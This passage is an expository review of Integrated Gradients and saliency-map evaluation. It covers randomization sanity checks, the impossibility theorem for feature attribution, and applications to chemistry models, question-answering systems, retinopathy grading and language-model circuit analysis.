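The input multiplier does not depend on the network, so it puts the same pattern into every map of an image. The proceedings text of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes an experiment that isolates this effect by multiplying ImageNet photographs with pairs of random vectors instead of gradients. The products stayed similar even when the vectors differed drastically. If a network's gradients look like noise, as they often do, multiplying them by the input may mostly return the input.

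A linear model illustrates the same point. If the output is w·x, the gradient is w, so random weights give a gradient of white noise. IG multiplies that noise by the image, which produces a noisy copy of the image. The formula in the proceedings text is (x − x̄) × w/2, where x̄ is the baseline, but the factor of 1/2 is a mistake. If w = 3 and the only feature rises from 0 to 2, the output rises by 6, so completeness requires an attribution of 6, but the printed formula gives 3. The mistake does not affect the argument, because halving every attribution leaves the pattern unchanged.

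Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the multiplier's effect by computing IG with and without it as they randomized an Inception network. Without the multiplier, the maps looked random from the third layer onward, and their structural similarity (SSIM) scores were almost half those of ordinary IG. Rank correlation fell to about zero for both versions, so the remaining similarity was mainly visual.

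Kokhlikyan and colleagues then repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. The attributions changed after randomization with or without the multiplier. BERT represents each word as a list of several hundred numbers, and the researchers added up the attributions over that list to get one score per word. These lists have no visible structure like the outline of a bird, and positive and negative values tend to cancel in the sum. The resemblance between attributions from trained and random networks is therefore partly due to the use of images, and results for photographs do not apply to text.

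Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier. This is a useful check, but attributions without the multiplier no longer add up to the change in output, so the two maps measure different things. In the two-pixel model f = (1 − x₁) + x₂, the attributions without the multiplier are −1 and 1 for every image. They depend only on the model, which favors them in the weight test, but they cannot explain why one image scored higher than another.

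Gupta and Arora (2019) proposed a fix that works on existing saliency methods. They compute a map for every possible label and use a competition between labels at each pixel to remove the less relevant pixels. The multiplier is the same for every label, so any difference between the maps must come from the network. Gupta and Arora report that this competition helps methods pass the randomization tests.

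Resemblance can also arise without the multiplier. Guided Backpropagation has no multiplier and does worse than IG. Adebayo and colleagues also found that a network with a single random 3 × 3 filter can produce saliency maps that look like edge drawings. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine overlapping filter positions are active. In a uniform region they are all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map even though the network is untrained.

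### Should the maps always change?

The correct maps for a trained network and a random one may sometimes be similar. In an MNIST image the digit is the only object, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit. If a random network responds to any bright strokes, a correct map for it could highlight the digit too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can therefore make a saliency method look insensitive to the network.

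They designed tasks in which the maps for trained and random networks ought to differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 tests, now gave clearly different maps. For the espresso and baboon, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one.

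Yona and Greenfeld compared example maps by eye and did not test IG, so their results do not show that IG's maps depend on what the network learned. The results do weaken the argument that a method is faulty because its maps look similar. Plain gradients also passed on the new tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld worry that almost every method would pass a well-designed test, which would make the test too weak to distinguish between methods.

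Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two kinds of evaluation. Guided Backpropagation did worse than gradients and IG on randomization tests. But when they replaced the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, Guided Backpropagation identified the patches that mattered to the network substantially better than IG did. Such ablation tests have problems too, including that their results depend on what replaces the patches, so they cannot show which evaluation is right.

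Part of the conflict comes from how the randomization tests measure similarity. For two patches A and B of a saliency map, SSIM is

(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the maps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and the second fraction is about C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is small when the maps vary a lot. A low SSIM counts as a good result, so a method that ignored the network and produced random noise would score very well. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and IG maps keep some of this noise despite the averaging, so a better score may only mean that the map is noisier.

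Binder and colleagues also point out that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map should assign the lake no importance before or after randomization. Strong signals also tend to keep outweighing weak ones. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups with the same number of signals, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's total has at most about a 3 percent chance of exceeding it.

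In some networks, skip connections carry signals past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of one such network, ResNet-34, and found that its class scores before and after were often strongly correlated. If randomizing a layer has little effect on the network, a faithful explanation should also change little.

These arguments are strongest when only some layers are random. Once the whole network is random, the lower layers have no learned features left, so the input multiplier and the architecture better explain why a bird remains visible in the map than these arguments do. Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's weights should affect its explanations. They would use the test only to detect whether there is an effect, not to rank the methods that show one.

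### Revising the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the weight test with a smooth version that makes two changes. It averages the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of an image before comparing networks, so a method gains less from being noisy, and it randomizes the lowest layers first. Gradient-based methods lost the most under this version, and the gap between the best and worst methods narrowed slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on VGG-16.

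Their efficient version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into bins and computes the entropy, a measure of how evenly the values spread over the bins. The score is

(entropy for the random network − entropy for the trained network) / entropy for the trained network

Random specks have about the same entropy for any network, so they score near zero and lose the advantage that noise had in the original test. But the score rests on the assumption that a faithful map becomes more complex when the network becomes random. For IG on MNIST with a black baseline, black pixels get zero attribution for both the trained and the random network, which limits how much the entropy can rise.

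The revisions changed the rankings considerably. Guided Backpropagation moved above plain gradients under the entropy version, reversing the 2018 order. No method did best on every task, and GradCAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, sometimes ranked below random attributions. However, every method's maps changed at least somewhat when the weights did, so all of them, including IG, passed the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues had recommended.

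Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests are. A reliable test should give stable results after small disturbances to the input or network and different results after large ones. On their scale, where 1 is perfect, all three tests scored between 0.52 and 0.74. Each new version scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, often by a small margin. Researchers have continued to use the older procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomizes an image classifier from the output layer down and reports that its saliency maps change a great deal.

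### What passing and failing establish

Passing a randomization test shows only that a map depends on the weights or the training labels. For example, someone could seed a random number generator with a network's weights and display its output as a saliency map. The map would change completely with any change to the weights but would explain nothing.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it, but only if the two networks should have had different maps. If a map stays the same when the network's behaviour has changed, it cannot help find faults in what the network learned. Before drawing that conclusion, a tester has to rule out other reasons for the similarity, such as pixels where the baseline forces the attribution to zero, attributions shown without their signs, or an image with only one object.

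IG's signed attributions change with the network's weights, but a picture of their absolute values can look convincing even if the network has learned nothing. A user can check a picture by making the same one for a copy of the network with randomized weights. If the two look alike, the picture is poor evidence of what the network learned, even if the underlying attributions differ.

Sundararajan and Taly's reply covered one method, IG, and one set of images. They aimed to show that the workshop paper had not proved local explanation methods untrustworthy, and they wrote that "we do not show that local explanation methods are trustworthy".

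## What an attribution lets one conclude about a model

Readers of an attribution may want to know how the model's output differs from its output at the baseline, how it would change if a feature changed, or what reasoning produced it. Suppose a bank's model scores a loan application, and IG gives income a large positive attribution. By completeness, the attributions sum to the difference between this application's score and the baseline's. But the applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a regulator may want to know whether the model treats income differently for older people. IG does not compute either.

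### Attributions and the effect of changing a feature

Suppose a model f has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Its output rises in a straight line from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 2, then falls in a straight line to f(2) = 1 and keeps falling after that. The slope is 2 on the first half of the path and −1 on the second, so it averages 1/2, and multiplying by the feature's change of 2 gives an attribution of +1. This is correct, because the output is 1 higher than at the baseline, but raising the feature from 2 would lower the output.

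If the three outputs are instead 0, 1 and 0, the slopes are 1 and −1, which cancel, so IG is 0. The output still depends on the feature, and it still falls if the feature rises.

One study of cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite this study in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* and show that this kind of inference is not guaranteed to hold in general for IG, SHAP or any similar method.

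### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user sees only the attributions and must choose between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Specificity is the chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is the value for the model on which the test does worst. The two add up to 1 for any guess that ignores the model. For example, a coin flip scores 0.5 on both, and always accepting the first description gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

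The theorem states that for every complete and linear attribution method, and every rule for interpreting its attributions,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

"Linear" here means that if a model adds up separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. IG meets this condition.

The theorem assumes that the baseline, or at least some of the baselines if several are averaged, lies outside the range of feature values that the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that combine the behaviour in question inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can behave this way.

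The one-feature example shows why the theorem holds. Completeness fixes the attribution at f(2) − f(0). Suppose the user asks whether the model's output rises or falls as x goes from 1.9 to 2.1. One model can rise throughout this range and another can fall, with both outputting 1 at x = 2. Outside the range the models can take any shape, so both can output 0 at the baseline and get an attribution of +1. No rule based only on this attribution can distinguish them. For models with many features, the proof uses functions of a single feature, and linearity ensures that the other features do not affect that feature's attribution.

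Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. In algorithmic recourse, someone wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result. In the search for spurious features, an auditor checks whether the output responds to something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. IG cannot guarantee better results than guessing on either task, but the plain gradient can if the changes are small enough, because it measures the slope at the input. In the example above, the slope is −1, which correctly predicts that raising the feature lowers the output.

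### From the worst case to trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues first considered a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, at the input x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution has the opposite sign to the local slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time if the average of xⁿ over the baselines is between 1/2 and 1.

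That condition is too weak. With n = 2, baselines of −0.8 and 0.8 both satisfy it, since both squares are 0.64. The slope at the input is 2a − 1. With a baseline of −0.8, IG is 0.36a − 1.8, which has the wrong sign when a is between 0.5 and 5, or about 31 percent of the time. With a baseline of 0.8, IG is 0.36a − 0.2, which has the wrong sign only about 2 percent of the time. The stated range holds if the baseline values average zero. How well IG predicts the effect of a change therefore depends heavily on the baseline, even for very simple models.

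They then ran experiments on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained 10 networks and picked 20 test examples. The classifiers were between 80 and 100 percent accurate. To measure how a network behaved, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points. They then checked whether attributions could predict the better direction and identify the features that affected the output most.

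IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Gradients and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

Some of IG's poor results may come from how the tests used it. The recourse test used an attribution above a threshold as a prediction that raising the feature would raise the output. One of the two baselines was the average of the data, so many features were below their baseline values. If a linear model has a weight of 2, the baseline is 0 and the input is −1, IG is −2, although raising the feature raises the output. Dividing IG by the input minus the baseline, here −1, would recover the correct slope. The other baseline set every feature to its minimum, so this difference was never negative, and IG generally did better with it. On MNIST, a black baseline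 also gives black pixels zero attribution, as it did in the randomization tests.

These details do not affect the theorem, which covers every possible rule for using the attributions. But its scope is narrower than the phrase "random guessing" suggests. Specificity and sensitivity are minimums over a huge class of models, so a rule that works for nearly every network people train could still score no better than chance. The theorem also does not apply when the user knows enough about the model to rule out the cases where the rule fails. In a linear model, IG divided by the input multiplier is exactly the feature's weight. If the user knows that the output only rises or only falls with a feature, the sign of the same ratio shows which. Nor does the theorem apply to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, which IG measures by construction.

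### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then testing the model on it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether increasing one feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01 or more, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature does. If the output has changed by 0.01 at some point, it must already have differed from its starting value during the preceding 0.01 of the feature's increase. Five evenly spaced queries, at increases of 0.01 to 0.05, are therefore sure to detect the change.

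Testing combinations of features takes many more queries, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For 10 watermark pixels and similar limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 random queries would detect a dependence over 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. IG needs far fewer evaluations but does not provide the same guarantee.

### Giving up completeness

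Another response is to change the axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) argues that Completeness and Sensitivity (b), combined with Linearity, leave too little freedom. It proves that any method satisfying all three equals the gradient at a chosen point times the input multiplier, plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, the remainder is small when the model is nearly linear. However, the paper's bound on the remainder grows with the number of features and with the model's curvature. A ReLU network has sharp corners, where curvature is unbounded, so the bound does little to show that IG must resemble gradient × input for such a network.

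They keep only Linearity and start from very simple models that output 1 inside a box and 0 elsewhere. Once they have chosen attributions for boxes, they approximate any continuous model by a weighted sum of boxes and add up the attributions. In one version for two features between 0 and 1, the attribution for the first feature is

∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

This is the model's average output when the first feature keeps its value and the second takes every value equally often. If the model is f = x₂, the first feature receives 1/2 although the output doesn't depend on it, which violates Sensitivity (b). If the model depends only on x₁, the formula returns f(x₁), which doesn't show whether the output rises or falls as x₁ increases. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to methods that drop completeness, but dropping it doesn't by itself make a method better at predicting the effect of a change.

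### Interactions that attributions hide

Integrated Gradients gives the models x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 the same attributions, (1/2, 1/2), at the input (1,1) with baseline (0,0). Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. At the point (α, α) on the straight path, the slope of x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is α, which averages 1/2 as α runs from 0 to 1. The slope of (x₁ + x₂)/2 with respect to x₁ is 1/2 along the whole path. By symmetry, the same is true for x₂.

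But the two models work differently. In the product, each feature contributes nothing when the other is 0, so setting x₁ to 0 reduces the output to 0. The features contribute independently in the average, so the same change leaves an output of 1/2. A list with one number per feature cannot show this difference. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that they had not addressed interactions between features or the logic a network uses.

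### Using attributions to find faults

Attributions can still help people discover what a model does if they follow up with other evidence. The 2017 paper gives an example from W1N2, a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. IG gave several atoms in the same molecule identical attributions even though they had different neighbours. This led the researchers to examine the architecture, and they found that it didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. All atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond therefore contributed identically.

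*Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (McCloskey, Taly and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger test in which the researchers knew the right answer. They invented 16 rules for which molecules "bind" to a protein, such as requiring a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl group. They trained two kinds of network on each rule and measured how well IG ranked the atoms in the rule above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the amine rule, both networks classified new molecules almost perfectly, but IG scored only 0.7 for one and 0.6 for the other.

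The attributions that looked wrong could have been due to errors in either IG or the networks, so McCloskey and colleagues altered molecules at the atoms where these attributions appeared. One altered molecule still satisfied the amine rule, but the network's estimated probability of binding fell from 0.97 to 0.20. They found at least one such failure for every rule on which IG had scored poorly, and concluded that the networks had learned accidental patterns in the data. The failures prove that the networks had not learned the rules, but not that every misplaced attribution was faithful.

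Even a faithful attribution may then mislead a chemist who hopes to learn how real molecules bind. Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, reached a similar conclusion with another attribution method. They traced most of the false positives to correlations between molecular fragments in the data.

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used IG to find weaknesses in systems that answer questions about images, tables and text passages. When asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, the image system answered "very". IG attributed little of this answer to most of the question's words, and the system gave the same answer when asked how spherical the bricks were. Across many questions, the system relied on generic words such as "how" and "what".

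The researchers then used such words to write phrases that add nothing to a question, such as "in not a lot of words". As a control, they used equally empty phrases made from words with low attributions, such as "answer this". The table counts an answer as correct only if the system gets it right with every phrase in the set.

| System | Original accuracy | With high-attribution phrases | With control phrases |
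|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 61.1% | 19% | 46.9% |
| Questions about tables | 33.5% | 3.3% | 27.1% |

The comparison for tables is uneven because it tests four misleading phrases against two controls, but two of the misleading phrases alone reduced accuracy to 5.6 percent. For the text system, Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 existing attacks that add a distracting sentence to the passage. They expected an attack to fail more often if the added sentence left out a noun or adjective that IG had ranked highly in the question. Such attacks failed 63 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the rest.

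These results are good evidence that IG identified words the systems relied on, because the researchers changed the words and observed the effect. They are also consistent with the impossibility theorem, which rules out a guarantee based on attributions alone but not using them to choose useful experiments.

### Doctors who see the heatmaps

A doctor reading a scan usually can't run experiments on the model. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) studied whether IG heatmaps help doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Ten ophthalmologists read 1,796 retinal images without help, with the model's predicted grades, or with the grades and a heatmap. The table shows their results for detecting moderate or worse disease.

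| Assistance | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Out of 1,000 patients with such disease, unaided doctors would miss 206, compared with 125 for doctors who saw the grades and 113 for those who also saw heatmaps. Most of the benefit came from the grades, and Sayres and colleagues found that adding heatmaps made no difference in most cases. In another abstract of the study, Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) give the sample as nine doctors and 1,804 images. They report that heatmaps gave extra help when the image was poor, when the model was unsure about a diseased eye, and when doctors often overlooked signs of advanced disease.

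Grades with heatmaps improved accuracy for patients with retinopathy but reduced it for patients without it (P = 0.006). The loss matters for screening because about 70 percent of the images showed no retinopathy, according to Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019). Google's announcement of the study, *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), reported the gain in accuracy but not the loss.

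With assistance, doctors also became more confident and took longer, although they sped up with practice. The study measured whether heatmaps improved the doctors' decisions, not whether the heatmaps were faithful to the model. A faithful heatmap could still draw attention to harmless spots on a healthy eye.

### Language models and their internal components

Researchers now also use IG to study signals inside language models. To test whether a connection between two components matters, they can replace its signal with the one from an altered prompt and measure the effect on the output. Doing this for every connection takes a lot of computation, so edge attribution patching estimates the effect by multiplying the change in the signal by a gradient. This estimate can miss an important connection if the gradient is taken at a point where the output barely changes with the signal. *Beyond Patching*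 (2026) describes a variant, EAP-IG, that instead averages the gradient along the line between the two prompts' embeddings.

The altered prompt serves as the baseline, so the user knows what comparison the scores describe. However, the embeddings change at a steady rate along the path and an internal signal may not, so multiplying the signal's total change by an average gradient no longer guarantees completeness. The choice of path also affects the results. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the components behind a behaviour, compared using a single line at the input with using a separate line at each layer. The single line scored higher in nine of eleven comparisons of how well the selected components preserve the model's performance.

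Researchers often judge attributions by whether they predict the effects of interventions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this criterion in its definition of faithfulness and also requires that training has prepared the model for the altered states. It argues that gradient methods fail to predict these effects because they measure sensitivity to much smaller changes than the ones people care about.

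In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared several attribution methods with interventions on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They trained small classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and applied IG to the classifiers. Then they strengthened each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in how strongly it predicted "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

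For a classifier with one hidden layer, IG's ranking of the features had a correlation of 0.28 with the size of their effects and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, with the direction. IG, SHAP and gradient × input agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

With a linear classifier, the weights alone predicted direction fairly well, with a correlation of 0.41, while the correlation for IG was again about −0.05. Averaging may explain much of this gap. IG multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its baseline, and Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the results over 2,000 sentences. If the baseline is close to the feature's average value, positive and negative distances nearly cancel, and the sign of the average is mostly due to chance. When they scored sentences individually with SHAP,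 which is identical to IG for a linear classifier, the correlation with direction was positive but small, at 0.14 among active features.

The attributions also explained the classifiers, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own behaviour. The classifiers were only about 75 percent accurate and may have relied on features that GPT-2 does not use to choose its next word. If so, an attribution could be faithful to the classifier but fail to predict what GPT-2 does.
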